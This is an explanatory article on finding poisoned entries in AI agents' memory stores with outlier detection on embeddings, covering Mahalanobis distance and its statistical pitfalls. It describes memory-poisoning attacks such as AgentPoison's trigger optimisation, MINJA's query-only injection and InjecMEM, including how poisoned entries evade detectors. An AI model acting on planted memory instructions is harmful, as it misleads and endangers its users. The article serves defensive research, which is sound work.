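# Finding poisoned entries in an AI agent's memory with unsupervised outlier detection on embeddings

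## How does an AI agent's memory work, and how does a false entry get in?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by calling tools, for example to read email, query a database or run code. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and that text is gone when the session ends. Developers therefore give many agents a memory store, a set of text entries that the agent keeps between sessions and searches when it needs context. Typical entries are a user's preferences, facts about a project, and notes on how the agent solved an earlier task.

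Memory poisoning means planting a false or malicious entry in an agent's memory to change what the agent does later. A single poisoned entry can affect many sessions, long after the email or web page that carried it has disappeared. One proposed defence examines the numerical vectors the agent uses to find its memories and flags those that fit poorly with the rest, without trying to judge whether an entry is true. This is outlier detection, and it is unsupervised when it needs no labelled examples of attacks. Mahalanobis distance, the local outlier factor, DBSCAN and the isolation forest are four standard unsupervised detectors. Whether they can find a poisoned entry depends a good deal on how the memory works and how the entry got in.

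### From an email to a search result

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes a simple case in which an office assistant monitors a user's inbox. An attacker sends an email claiming that a colleague's email address has changed, and the assistant saves the new address to memory as it would any other news. Some weeks later, the user asks the assistant to write to that colleague. The assistant retrieves the false address and sends the message to the attacker.

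Depending on its design, the assistant may store the email word for word, a summary of it, or a few extracted facts. A detector that inspects the store therefore examines text that may differ from what the attacker wrote. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, measured how this rewriting affects four published attacks on four open-source memory systems. Later queries retrieved the attack text 93.1% of the time when the researchers put it directly into the store, and 77.9% of the time when the memory systems rewrote it first.

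To make an entry searchable, the agent passes it through an encoder, a trained neural network that assigns to each text a vector of several hundred or more numbers. This vector is the text's embedding, and texts on similar matters get nearby embeddings. The small public encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2, for example, produces 384 numbers per text. When a new query arrives, the agent embeds it too and compares it with every entry by cosine similarity, which for two vectors u and v is

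cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The agent then copies the k entries with the highest similarity into the model's context, next to the user's request. Usually k is small. For example, *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents, which fetched three, four and five records respectively.

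Scaling every embedding to length one leaves the cosines unchanged and gives a simple link to ordinary (Euclidean) distance:

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u·v = 2(1 − cos(u, v)).

For embeddings scaled to length 1, a cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to a distance of √0.4, or about 0.63. The most similar entries are also the nearest, so a detector that measures distances between memories judges closeness the same way the agent's search does.

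In the agents that Dong and colleagues studied, each record contains an earlier query and the reasoning that followed it, but the search compares only the queries. Harmful content in the reasoning is therefore missing from the search vectors, and a detector that reuses them can't examine it. To include the reasoning, the designer would have to embed the whole record separately. Some systems use more than cosine similarity. MemoryOS, a memory system with short-, mid- and long-term layers, also scores keyword overlap when it files a conversation under a topic. In both designs, similarity decides the ranking and trust plays no part in it, which *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out is true of retrieval in general.

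### Ways into the store

The email in the example is one route among several. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four write channels, according to what sets off the write and what determines its content:

- **Explicit instruction.** A text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent obeys. A web page might ask it to remember that the user prefers to skip two-factor authentication.
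- **Standing policy.** The agent's system prompt, the developer's fixed instructions, tells it to save whatever seems relevant. A document that presents a false network procedure as routine can qualify without containing any command.
- **Compaction.** When the context fills up or the session ends, the agent condenses the history and stores the summary. Claims that recur across several inputs look important and tend to survive.
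- **Experience to procedure.** The agent turns a finished task into a reusable skill, along with any step that an attacker managed to slip into the task.

The same researchers built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases, and ran it on two open-source agents, HERMES and OpenClaw, the second of which lacks the fourth channel. On average, malicious content entered memory in 34.25% of cases on OpenClaw and 66.67% on HERMES. Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to HERMES's more permissive saving policy and its low compaction threshold of 2,200 characters. The gap was widest for false facts presented as ordinary knowledge, which OpenClaw stored 8.33% of the time and HERMES 64.50%. The comparison between the two designs is more informative than the absolute rates, because both agents ran on the same language model and, in several task domains, the benchmark supplied the attack text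 as a labelled block of external data, whereas a deployed agent would have fetched it with a tool.

### Three attacks that detectors have to face

Tests of detectors often use the same three attacks. *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) orders them by the access they require: the first requires write access to the memory store, the second requires the ability to send queries, and the third requires a single interaction.

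*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes the most about the attacker, who must be able to insert a few records directly, know the encoder, and have a chosen trigger phrase appear in the user's later query. Each planted record pairs an ordinary query containing the trigger with a harmful action, such as a sudden stop for a driving agent. The attacker chooses the trigger so that any text containing it lands in a compact region of the embedding space, away from the benign entries. The triggers also worked fairly well on encoders they weren't designed for. Queries without the trigger retrieve ordinary memories, and the agent's normal accuracy hardly changes.

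An attack can succeed with very few poisoned records. The driving agent had about 23,000 memories, of which 20 were poisoned. Across three agents, every retrieved record was poisoned for 81.2% of triggered queries, and 62.6% of test cases ended in the intended harm. These averages include one agent that searched a collection of Wikipedia passages, which is document retrieval rather than a memory of past tasks. The medical-records agent did use such a memory, with 2 poisoned records added to about 700. For that agent, every retrieved record was poisoned for between 96.7% and 100% of triggered queries, depending on the language model and the encoder.

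MINJA, an attack by Dong and colleagues, needs only a regular user's access, but it assumes that all users share one memory store. The attacker's questions lead the agent to write the false reasoning itself. In a medical agent, the resulting record might hold a normal-looking question about patient A, followed by reasoning that says A's data are now filed under patient B. When someone later asks about A, the agent retrieves the record and imitates it. On average, 98.2% of the attack queries produced such a record, and 76.8% of the victims' queries then led the agent to produce the malicious reasoning.

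The stores in these experiments were tiny. They began with four records or none, and the researchers mixed 10 or 15 attack queries with 30 or 50 benign ones, so poisoned entries made up at least a fifth of the store. More benign records can weaken the attack. On one hospital dataset, its success rate fell from 68.9% with 25 benign queries to 31.1% with 100, but it stayed above 80% on another hospital dataset and a shopping task.

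*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs only one interaction with the agent. It assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the agent's language model but no access to the memory store or the encoder. The attack leaves one record, which contains a long passage dense with the vocabulary of a target topic, such as health, and a short machine-optimised string that steers the model once the record is in its context. On MemoryOS, queries on the topic retrieved the record 46.5% of the time, and the model produced the attacker's output in 76.6% of those cases, for a joint rate of 35.6%. On MemGPT, an older memory system, the joint rate was 18.1%. The attack mainly suits systems that keep the original wording, because rewriting can destroy the string.

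### Stored, retrieved, acted on

The InjecMEM figures separate outcomes that other studies sometimes run together. An agent may store a poisoned entry and never retrieve it. It may also retrieve the entry and ignore it. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, traced all three steps in five memory systems. They placed one malicious instruction in a tool's output during the first task, and then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks in the same domain. These are the results for instructions that the researchers had not tuned to the memory system:

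| Memory system | Runs in which the poison was stored | Later tasks in which it was retrieved | Later tasks in which the agent acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% |

Graphiti stored the poison almost every time but returned it in only a third of later tasks. Its search returns facts about relations between entities, and in one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, those facts omitted the instruction even though the stored record contained it word for word. Other memories also compete with the poison for retrieval. In a harder setting that mixed four task domains, about fifty sessions of harmless conversation beforehand cut Letta's retrieval rate from 55.7% to 7.9%, and the agent never acted on the poison in later tasks.

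Papers on memory poisoning use "retrieval success" to mean different things, so the label can be misleading. Dash and colleagues' "retrieval success rate" is the share of stored entries that changed the agent's later behaviour (17.40% on OpenClaw, 64.70% on HERMES). Chen and colleagues count a retrieval as successful only if all the returned records are poisoned. Gowda uses a more common definition, the share of targeted queries that return at least one poisoned entry. That share also depends on the test queries. For AgentPoison, Gowda measured 25% with plain queries and 100% when the queries contained the trigger, as the attack specifies.

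A detector can get a respectable score without preventing any harm if it catches only poisoned entries that no query would ever have retrieved.

### Where a detector can run

A detector can first check a new entry at write time, before the agent saves it. Gowda's detector does this, and *The Price of Safety* lists anomaly scoring by embedding similarity among the write-time defences. The check takes little computation because it examines only one vector, and it stops a flagged entry before any query can retrieve it. But it needs existing entries or queries for comparison, which a new agent does not have, and the user loses a genuine memory whenever the detector raises a false alarm.

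A periodic audit examines the whole store at once, so it can compare a suspicious entry with all the others, including those that arrived later. It can also detect groups of entries that looked harmless when they arrived one at a time. Until the audit runs, the agent keeps using any poisoned entries and may copy their content into new memories. With A-MEM, Yang and colleagues found that about 40% of the retrievals containing poison included an entry written or altered after the original session. An audit that deletes only the first entry would leave those copies in place.

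The last chance to check for a false entry is at retrieval, when the detector examines only the k entries about to enter the context. Three to five vectors are far too few to establish what is normal, so the detector must learn that from the store beforehand. But it can use the user query that triggered the retrieval, which the other two checks don't have. Some designs don't allow this check. HERMES loads its persistent memory into the system prompt at the start of each session without a search, so a detector there would have to examine everything it loads.

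### Counting hits and false alarms

Wherever it runs, a detector gives each entry an outlier score, which is higher the less well the entry fits the rest of the data, and flags the entry if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose a store holds 1,000 benign entries and 10 poisoned ones, and a detector produces these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned entries | 8 | 2 | 10 |
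| Benign entries | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of poisoned entries that the detector flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of benign entries that it flags, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Even at a 5% false-alarm rate, 50 of the 58 flags are wrong, because benign entries far outnumber poisoned ones.

Both rates change with the threshold. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random poisoned entry scores higher than a random benign one. The store above has 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 pairs of one poisoned and one benign entry. If the poisoned entry scores higher in 9,300 of them, the AUROC is 0.93. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average. A value below 0.5 means that poisoned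 entries tend to get lower outlier scores than benign ones, which can happen when the embeddings of an attacker's text fall in the middle of the data.

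## Why might a poisoned memory stand out among embeddings?

An outlier detector can give poisoned entries high scores only if their embeddings differ from the benign ones in the way the detector measures. The four detectors measure different things, but all rely on the assumption that benign entries fill the dense regions of the embedding space, while poisoned entries are few and lie elsewhere. In *MemAudit*, Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026) state a version of this assumption for agent memory, where they expect benign memories to have coherent neighbourhoods and poisoned ones to have weak or inconsistent links to nearby entries.

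Outlier detection assumes that poisoned entries are rare, that they differ from benign entries, and that the encoder captures the difference. Any of these assumptions can fail on its own.

### How the assumption can fail

Poisoned entries may no longer stand out as rare when an attacker plants enough of them to form their own region. Tan and colleagues built an audit tool and tested it on MINJA, the attack that needs only a regular user's queries. The tool replays a harmful task with one memory removed at a time to find which one caused the harm, and it combines the result with a score for how strongly each memory contradicts similar ones. In a question-answering task, deleting the top-ranked memories cut the attack's success rate to between 0% and 10% when a fifth of the store was poisoned. When a quarter was poisoned, the attack still succeeded 40% to 70% of the time, depending on the language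 model. In a shopping task, the repair worked at 15% poison and failed at 24%. Tan and colleagues attribute the failures to poisoned entries beginning to support one another and form a coherent cluster. That explanation also applies to the four detectors, but the percentages don't, because the tool does more than outlier detection.

Poisoned records can also be clustered together even when they are rare in the memory as a whole. AgentPoison's 20 records were a tiny fraction of the driving agent's memory, but each was close to the other 19. A detector that compared one of these records with its ten nearest neighbours would mostly be comparing it with other poisoned records.

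A poisoned entry does not stand out when its content resembles that of honest entries. The false email address in the office-assistant example would read the same if the colleague really had changed address. *DriftGuard* (2026) lists two recent attacks of this sort. MemMorph disguises malicious records as technical facts to influence which tool the agent picks, and MemCollusion spreads its content over several fragments that are individually harmless.

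The encoder may also miss a difference that is obvious to a human reader. In the agents that embed only the earlier query, the vector does not encode the harmful reasoning. Even when the encoder reads the whole text, it mainly places texts by subject, and a true and a false statement about the same thing share their subject. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from document retrieval, in which the question was which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, belongs to. Five poisoned passages named Montgomery County, and four benign ones correctly named Lehigh County. A clustering algorithm put all nine in one group and left out only an apartment listing, even though one poisoned passage explicitly denied that the town was in Lehigh County.

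### Four places where a poisoned entry can lie

A poisoned entry must lie near some query for the agent to retrieve it. It can still lie far from all other memories, in a tight group of near-copies, unusually close to the queries the attacker targets, or inside an ordinary group of benign entries. An entry can fit more than one of these descriptions because its distance to queries doesn't determine its distance to other memories.

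All four detectors can in principle flag a lone, distant entry. But such an entry is of little use to an attacker without some control over the query, because most ordinary queries are embedded near ordinary memories. AgentPoison gets that control through its trigger phrase, and Chen and colleagues report that the attack can work with a single planted record.

With several records, AgentPoison produces a tight group instead. Its search for a trigger x minimises a weighted sum of two quantities, averaged over sample queries q:

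L_uni = −average of ‖E(q ⊕ x) − cₙ‖

L_cpt = average of ‖E(q ⊕ x) − Ē(x)‖

Here E is the encoder, q ⊕ x is the query with the trigger inserted, the cₙ are the centres of the benign groups, and Ē(x) is the mean embedding of the triggered queries. Lowering L_uni pushes triggered queries away from the benign groups, and lowering L_cpt pulls them together. The planted records use triggered queries as their search keys, so their embeddings fall in the same region. *MemVenom* (2026), which attacks web agents through a visual trigger, shows a similar movement in a projection of the embeddings, where the triggered queries start among the benign screenshots and end in a separate cluster.

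Gowda uses closeness to the targeted queries as the signal. Poisoning works because the entry lies near the victim's queries, so an entry that lies closer to them than benign entries usually do is suspicious. None of the four detectors can measure this from the memories alone, because it requires a query-aware score, which compares each entry with the queries users send. The signal is probably weaker in agents whose search keys are earlier queries, because benign entries in those agents also resemble queries.

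A detector can't identify a poisoned entry by its position if the entry lies inside an ordinary group of benign entries. The false email address probably lies in such a group, next to correct contact details.

| Position of the poisoned entry | What a detector would have to flag | Which detectors could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Alone and far away | Sparse points | All four |
| Tight group of near-copies | Small dense groups | DBSCAN, if the user treats suspicious clusters as outliers; Mahalanobis distance, if the group lies far from a clean calibration set; the local outlier factor and isolation forest less reliably, because of masking |
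| Unusually close to targeted queries | High similarity to queries | None of the four from memories alone; a query-aware score |
| Inside a benign group | Nothing visible in the embedding | None |

Detecting a lone poisoned entry and detecting a tight group of them require opposite rules. In another example from Jiao and colleagues, a search for a question about an award to the footballer Peter Schmeichel returned ten passages. The five poisoned passages each had a nearest neighbour at a distance of 0.32 to 0.36, compared with 0.61 to 0.95 for the five harmless ones. A rule that removes the most isolated passages first would have removed all five harmless passages before any poisoned one.

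GuardRAG uses the reverse rule. It scores only clusters of at least three documents, multiplying each cluster's relevance to the query by measures of its size and compactness, and deletes the cluster with the highest score. In the Schmeichel case, this removed all five poisoned passages and nothing else. But the rule can never remove a poisoned passage that stands alone, and it is more likely to remove benign passages when they agree with each other. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages to a clean collection, the share of benign documents that GuardRAG removed rose from 11.4% to 35.6%, and the accuracy of the answers fell from 90% to 72%. A memory store would have the same problem with a weekly reminder or a preference that the user keeps repeating. A defender can run both rules, but would then get the false alarms from both.

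### Where researchers have found the poison

The most detailed measurements come from document retrieval. Jiao and colleagues tested three attacks on three question-answering datasets, with 100 questions for each combination. In 896 of the 900 cases, the retrieved poisoned documents were closer to one another on average than to the benign ones. In 862 cases, the clustering algorithm put all of them in a single group. These are some of the average distances, for embeddings scaled to length one:

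| Attack and dataset | Between poisoned documents | Between benign documents | From poisoned to benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box, Natural Questions | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box, MS MARCO | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box, MS MARCO | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| POISONCRAFT, HotpotQA | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The PoisonedRAG and POISONCRAFT attacks plant passages written to match particular questions. Unlike the black-box version, the white-box version of PoisonedRAG also uses the encoder's gradients to tune the wording. The poisoned passages were far more alike (a distance of 0.38, or a cosine similarity of about 0.93) than benign passages on the same question (0.68, or about 0.77).

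On MS MARCO, a collection of web pages, both versions of PoisonedRAG put the poison closer to the benign documents than these were to one another. The poison there was in the middle of the search results. Even where it lay further out, a rule based on isolation could point the wrong way. Take five poisoned and five benign documents with the distances for Natural Questions. The average distance from one document to the other nine is

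- (4 × 0.38 + 5 × 0.72) / 9 ≈ 0.57 for a poisoned document, and
- (4 × 0.68 + 5 × 0.72) / 9 ≈ 0.70 for a benign one.

A score that rises with average distance would therefore rank the benign documents as more suspicious than the poisoned ones. In a full store with thousands of benign entries, the five poisoned entries would hardly affect each other's average distances, so the ranking could reverse.

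Some of this concentration follows from how the attacks work. For each question, the attacker wrote up to five passages supporting the same false answer, and five honest passages making the same narrow claim would also lie close together. If an attacker plants only one memory, there is no group to find. Jiao and colleagues note that the pattern becomes too weak to rely on when a search returns only a few poisoned documents.

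Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), who also study document retrieval, are more pessimistic about embeddings in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*. They argue that poisoned documents and relevant clean ones both lie near the query, so a classifier that uses only the vectors will confuse them. They support this with a plot of 100 queries and the five most relevant clean and poisoned documents for each. They also tried filtering documents by the length of their embedding vectors, which removed at most 1.9% of PoisonedRAG's documents on any of three datasets.

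This evidence is weaker than the argument it supports. The plot keeps only two dimensions, and groups that overlap there may separate in the several hundred others. The filter ignores the vector's direction, which cosine similarity compares. GuardRAG's results show that distances among poisoned documents can differ from distances among clean ones, even when both groups are relevant to the query. Kim and colleagues' point holds best for a single poisoned document, because it has no other poisoned documents to measure distances to.

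Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, found a difference that doesn't depend on a group. They attacked medical and legal document collections by appending the attacker's text t to an expected query q. When the two texts have nearly perpendicular embeddings, the addition moves the query's embedding by a vector δ that is roughly perpendicular to it. The similarity score, here the inner product, then hardly changes:

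E(q) · E(q ⊕ t) = E(q) · (E(q) + δ) ≈ ‖E(q)‖².

The poisoned document thus matches the query about as well as the query matches itself. The clean documents that the search returned tended to be perpendicular to the query, so the poisoned document also lay roughly perpendicular to them, in a direction along which they varied little. In a medical textbook collection, neither vector length nor Euclidean distance separated poisoned documents from clean ones, but a distance adjusted for the spread of the clean data did. Mahalanobis distance makes this type of adjustment. The result depends on questions differing from textbook prose, and an agent's memories may be much closer in style to its user's queries.

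What counts as unusual also depends on the rest of the collection. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, planted documents about subjects such as bypassing authentication in two collections: 96,561 Wikipedia articles from the FEVER dataset and 67,941 questions and answers from Security Stack Exchange, a forum for security specialists. One detector scored each document x by its distance from the mean embedding ē of the collection:

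score(x) = 1 − cos(E(x), ē).

Its best F1 was 0.182 on Wikipedia and 0.014 on the security forum. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of flags that are correct. A detector that catches every poisoned document would get 0.182 if one flag in ten were correct, and 0.014 if about one in 140 were. A clustering detector also scored 0.182 on Wikipedia, but only 0.003 on the forum. Text about disabling security checks is routine on a security forum, so it would stand out less there than in an encyclopaedia.

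Thornton describes the detection results as exploratory, and the comparison of the two collections used only nine attacks on each. Both centroid scores are too low for practical use. Still, the direction of the difference makes sense and should hold for memory too. A planted note about turning off a firewall would stand out more in a travel assistant's memory than in that of a network administrator's agent.

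### Why a personal memory store is a hard case

A personal assistant's memory is small and covers unrelated subjects. Gowda gives 100 to 1,000 entries as the typical range for one user, compared with tens of thousands or millions of documents in the retrieval experiments. Gowda's synthetic test store had seven categories, including calendar events, user preferences, configuration settings and past conversations. If 100 entries were spread evenly among them, each category would hold about 14, too few to form much of a dense region. In such a store, Mahalanobis distance flagged 96.4% of the benign entries, which Gowda attributed to the diversity of the memories.

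*MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark for memory attacks, also uses small and mixed histories. Its tests of the memory systems Mem0 and MemGPT use histories of 50, 200 or 500 records. About 90% of the records come from domains other than the test case's, so a 50-record history has only about five from the same domain. The researchers chose this mix, so it doesn't measure what real users store.

The assumption is more plausible for a specialised agent. A driving agent's memories all describe driving, so an entry about something else would stand out. But uniform subject matter can also help an attack. MINJA's entries reached 14% of the targeted queries in Gowda's mixed store, compared with 58% in a more uniform store that included encyclopaedia passages.

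A personal store also contains many honest entries that have no close neighbour because the matter came up only once. Suppose an assistant holds 300 memories. Of these, 140 concern a software project, 90 are calendar entries, and 69 are about travel and food. The remaining one says that the user is allergic to penicillin, which the user mentioned once, two years ago. An attacker has replaced nothing but has added one false memory, which gives new bank details for a supplier. A simple detector scores each memory by the distance to its nearest neighbour. With invented but reasonable similarities, the scores might be:

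| Memory | Nearest neighbour | Cosine similarity | Outlier score (distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin allergy (true) | Reminder of a dental appointment | 0.35 | 1.14 |
| Typical project note (true) | Another project note | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Supplier's bank details (false) | Note about the supplier's last invoice | 0.80 | 0.63 |

The allergy scores highest of the three, and the poisoned entry scores below a typical benign one. If the detector flags the three highest-scoring memories, the top 1% of the store, it will probably flag the allergy but not the bank details.

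A rule that flags isolated entries for deletion also tends to remove the legitimate memories that are hardest to replace. A memory without close neighbours is often the only record of its fact, so deleting it loses the information, whereas deleting one of several similar project notes loses little.

The attacker could also contradict the allergy entry with a memory saying that the user has been tested and can take penicillin. If its similarity to the true entry is 0.90, the distance between them is 0.45. Each is now the other's nearest neighbour, so both score 0.45, well below the typical project note. The false entry has made the true one look ordinary, and the scores can't be used to tell which is true.

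## How does Mahalanobis distance score a memory?

Mahalanobis distance, which the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936, measures how far a point lies from the centre of a set of data, relative to how much the data vary in that direction. To score a memory, a detector needs the memory's embedding x, the mean m of a set of reference embeddings, and their covariance matrix S. For embeddings of d numbers, S is a d × d table that holds the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. The outlier score is the squared distance

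D²(x) = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m).

The formula is easier to read in terms of the data's principal components, which are perpendicular directions along which the deviations are uncorrelated. If zᵢ is the memory's deviation from the mean along component i, and λᵢ is the variance of the reference data along it, then

D²(x) = z₁²/λ₁ + z₂²/λ₂ + … + z_d²/λ_d.

A small deviation in a direction where the data vary little can therefore add more to the score than a large deviation in a direction where they vary a lot.

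The reference embeddings can come from a calibration set of entries believed benign, or from the whole store during an audit. The formula behaves quite differently in the two cases.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose an encoder produced only two numbers per text, and across the benign entries each number had mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. The benign entries would then form a narrow ellipse along the diagonal, with variance 1.8 in the direction (1, 1) and 0.2 in the direction (1, −1).

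A memory at (2, 2) and another at (2, −2) both lie √8, or about 2.83, from the mean, so ordinary distance can't separate them. The first lies along the ellipse's long axis and scores 8/1.8 ≈ 4.4, while the second lies along its short axis and scores 8/0.2 = 40. For Gaussian data in two dimensions, the share of entries that score above t is e^(−t/2), so about 11% of benign entries would score higher than the first memory and about two in a billion would score higher than the second.

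Correcting for shape can greatly improve detection. Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, looked for defects in photographs of products and materials, using the internal features of an image classifier. The AUROC was 0.829 for plain distance from the mean and 0.851 when they rescaled each feature separately. With Mahalanobis distance, which also accounts for correlations between features, it was 0.967.

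The method assumes that benign data form one roughly elliptical cloud. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) gives the more exact condition that the density must have a single peak and fall steadily as D² increases. Embeddings scaled to length one lie on a sphere, so they can't be exactly Gaussian, but the embedded memories of an agent with one narrow job may come close enough.

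### Stores with several topics

An assistant's memory usually covers several topics, and their overall mean may fall where there are no benign entries. Suppose half the entries are about travel and centre on (−5, 0), and half are about a software project and centre on (5, 0). Within each topic, the variance is 1 in each direction. The overall mean is (0, 0). The overall variance is 1 vertically but 26 horizontally, because the horizontal variance includes the gap between the topics.

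An attacker plants a note telling the assistant to charge travel bookings to the project's company card. The note concerns both topics, and its embedding might fall halfway between them:

| Entry | Position | D² from the overall mean | D² from the nearest topic's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical project note (benign) | (5, 0) | 0.96 | 0 |
| Unusual project note (benign) | (5, 2) | 4.96 | 4 |
| Note about the company card (poisoned) | (0, 0) | 0 | 25 |

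The poisoned note gets the lowest possible score with a single mean. With one mean per topic, it is five standard deviations from either topic's mean and scores far above both benign notes.

The fix is to compute D² from each cluster's mean and keep the smallest value. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) describes this version for image classifiers, where the training labels supply the classes. A memory store has no labels, so the defender has to find the clusters with an algorithm and decide how many there are.

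Clustering also leaves fewer entries for estimating each topic's covariance. If 1,000 memories fell evenly into seven topics, each would have about 143, too few to estimate a separate 384-dimensional covariance matrix. The usual compromise is to subtract the cluster mean from each entry and estimate one shared matrix from the differences. This assumes that every topic has the same shape and spread, which seems doubtful for a store with both short calendar entries and long conversation summaries.

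An attacker can also benefit from the repair. If the algorithm gives a tight group of poisoned entries its own mean, each entry is very close to that mean and gets a score near zero.

### Too many dimensions for the number of entries

Estimating S is harder in high dimensions than in the two-dimensional example. For embeddings of 384 numbers, S has 384 × 385 / 2 = 73,920 distinct values, and the detector must estimate all of them from the reference entries.

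The covariance matrix S has no inverse when there are fewer entries than dimensions. For example, 300 memories with 384-dimensional embeddings can vary in at most 299 directions after the detector subtracts their mean. The measured variance in the other 85 is zero, so the formula would divide by zero. Some software uses a pseudo-inverse instead, which leaves those directions out, so a new entry could deviate in any of them without raising its score.

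The pseudo-inverse is even less useful in an audit that scores the same 300 memories. If no memory is an exact combination of the others, they all get the same score, (n − 1)²/n = 299²/300 ≈ 298, whatever their text, so the detector can't rank them.

With more entries than dimensions, the inverse exists but can still give misleading distances. The following derivation assumes ideal Gaussian data. Let μ and Σ be the true mean and covariance, and let x be a new benign entry that was not used to estimate m and S.

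1. The estimated mean has its own error, with covariance Σ/n. The difference x − m therefore has covariance (1 + 1/n)Σ.
2. The inverse of an estimated covariance matrix is too large on average. For Gaussian data, the expected value of S⁻¹ is Σ⁻¹ (n − 1)/(n − d − 2), provided that n > d + 2.
3. Combining the two gives an expected score of (1 + 1/n) d (n − 1)/(n − d − 2).

For d = 384 and n = 1,000, this is 1.001 × 384 × 999 / 614 ≈ 625. If m and S were exact, D² would follow a chi-square distribution with 384 degrees of freedom, which has a mean of 384 and a 99th percentile of about 451. A defender who uses 451 as the threshold to get a 1% false alarm rate will instead flag nearly every new benign entry.

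The exact distribution of D² for a new Gaussian entry is a rescaled F distribution, which gives the false-alarm rate for other sample sizes:

| Reference entries | Expected D² of a new benign entry | New benign entries above 451 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,684 | more than 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 625 | more than 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 476 | about 73% |
| 5,000 | 416 | about 13% |
| 10,000 | 399 | about 4% |

Even 10,000 entries, far more than most personal stores hold, give about four times the intended false-alarm rate.

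A developer can easily miss this problem by testing the detector on the same 1,000 entries that were used to compute m and S. Their average score is 383.6, almost exactly the textbook value, and only about 0.1% exceed 451, so the test will show hardly any false alarms. But if the agent then uses the detector to check new memories before saving them, it will reject almost all of those memories.

Rippel and colleagues saw this kind of failure with real images. They set a chi-square cut-off meant to flag 0.3% of normal images, and it flagged 99.8%. After they added altered copies of the images to the training data, the cut-off still flagged 13.5% of normal images with the smaller of two networks. The same effect may have added to the false alarms in Gowda's test on agent memory, where Mahalanobis distance flagged nearly all the benign entries.

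Setting the cut-off using benign entries outside the reference set would remove most of the excess alarms, but the ranking of entries would still suffer because the errors in S differ between directions. In *Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices*, Ledoit and Wolf (2012) recall their earlier proof that the largest estimated variances tend to be too high and the smallest too low. If the true variance is 1 in all 384 directions and there are 1,000 entries, random-matrix theory puts the estimated variances between about 0.14 and 2.62. The detector would then weight a deviation along one component about 18 times as heavily as an equal deviation along another, purely because of sampling error.

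### Shrinkage

Shrinkage reduces this error by mixing S with a matrix that treats all directions alike:

S_β = (1 − β) S + β (tr S / d) I.

Here tr S / d is the average variance, I is the identity matrix, and β is a number between 0 and 1. The principal components keep their directions, but every variance moves towards the average. With β = 0.1, the range of variances in the last example narrows from 0.14–2.62 to 0.23–2.46, and the ratio of the largest to the smallest falls from about 18 to 11. A variance of zero becomes a tenth of the average, so S_β has an inverse even when the store has fewer entries than dimensions.

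Shrinkage discards some of the information about shape. At β = 1, D² is the ordinary squared distance divided by a constant, and ordinary distance could not separate the two memories in the two-dimensional example. Ledoit and Wolf derived a formula for the β that minimises the expected squared error of the estimated covariance matrix. But that β may not be the best one for detecting poison, and a defender usually has no labelled poison to test different values on.

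Ledoit and Wolf found that this kind of mixing captures most of the possible improvement when the number of dimensions is large relative to the number of entries, or when the true variances are similar. *Stable Estimation of a Covariance Matrix Guided by Nuclear Norm Penalties* (2013) notes that the gain over the unmodified matrix can be marginal when the variances differ widely. Embeddings from a store with a few dominant topics probably have widely differing variances, so nonlinear shrinkage, which corrects each variance by a different amount, may suit them better.

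### Projection onto principal components

A defender can also reduce the number of dimensions by keeping only the principal components with the most variance. With 50 components and 1,000 entries, the expected score of a new benign entry is about 53, close to the ideal 50. The 99% chi-square cut-off would then wrongly flag 2% to 3% of new benign entries.

Projection may discard the direction that separates poisoned memories from benign ones. The leading components describe how benign memories differ from one another, for example by topic. An attacker's text may differ from benign memories in a respect that hardly varies among them, and that difference would appear in the components the defender dropped.

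This happened in the image experiments, where the AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.934 when Rippel and colleagues dropped the components that together held just 1% of the variance. Dropping 5% reduced it to 0.871. Keeping only the components that held the last 1% still gave 0.961. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* gives a similar account of another image classifier, for which unfamiliar images and images altered to fool the classifier varied more than ordinary ones even along components that explained little of the ordinary variance.

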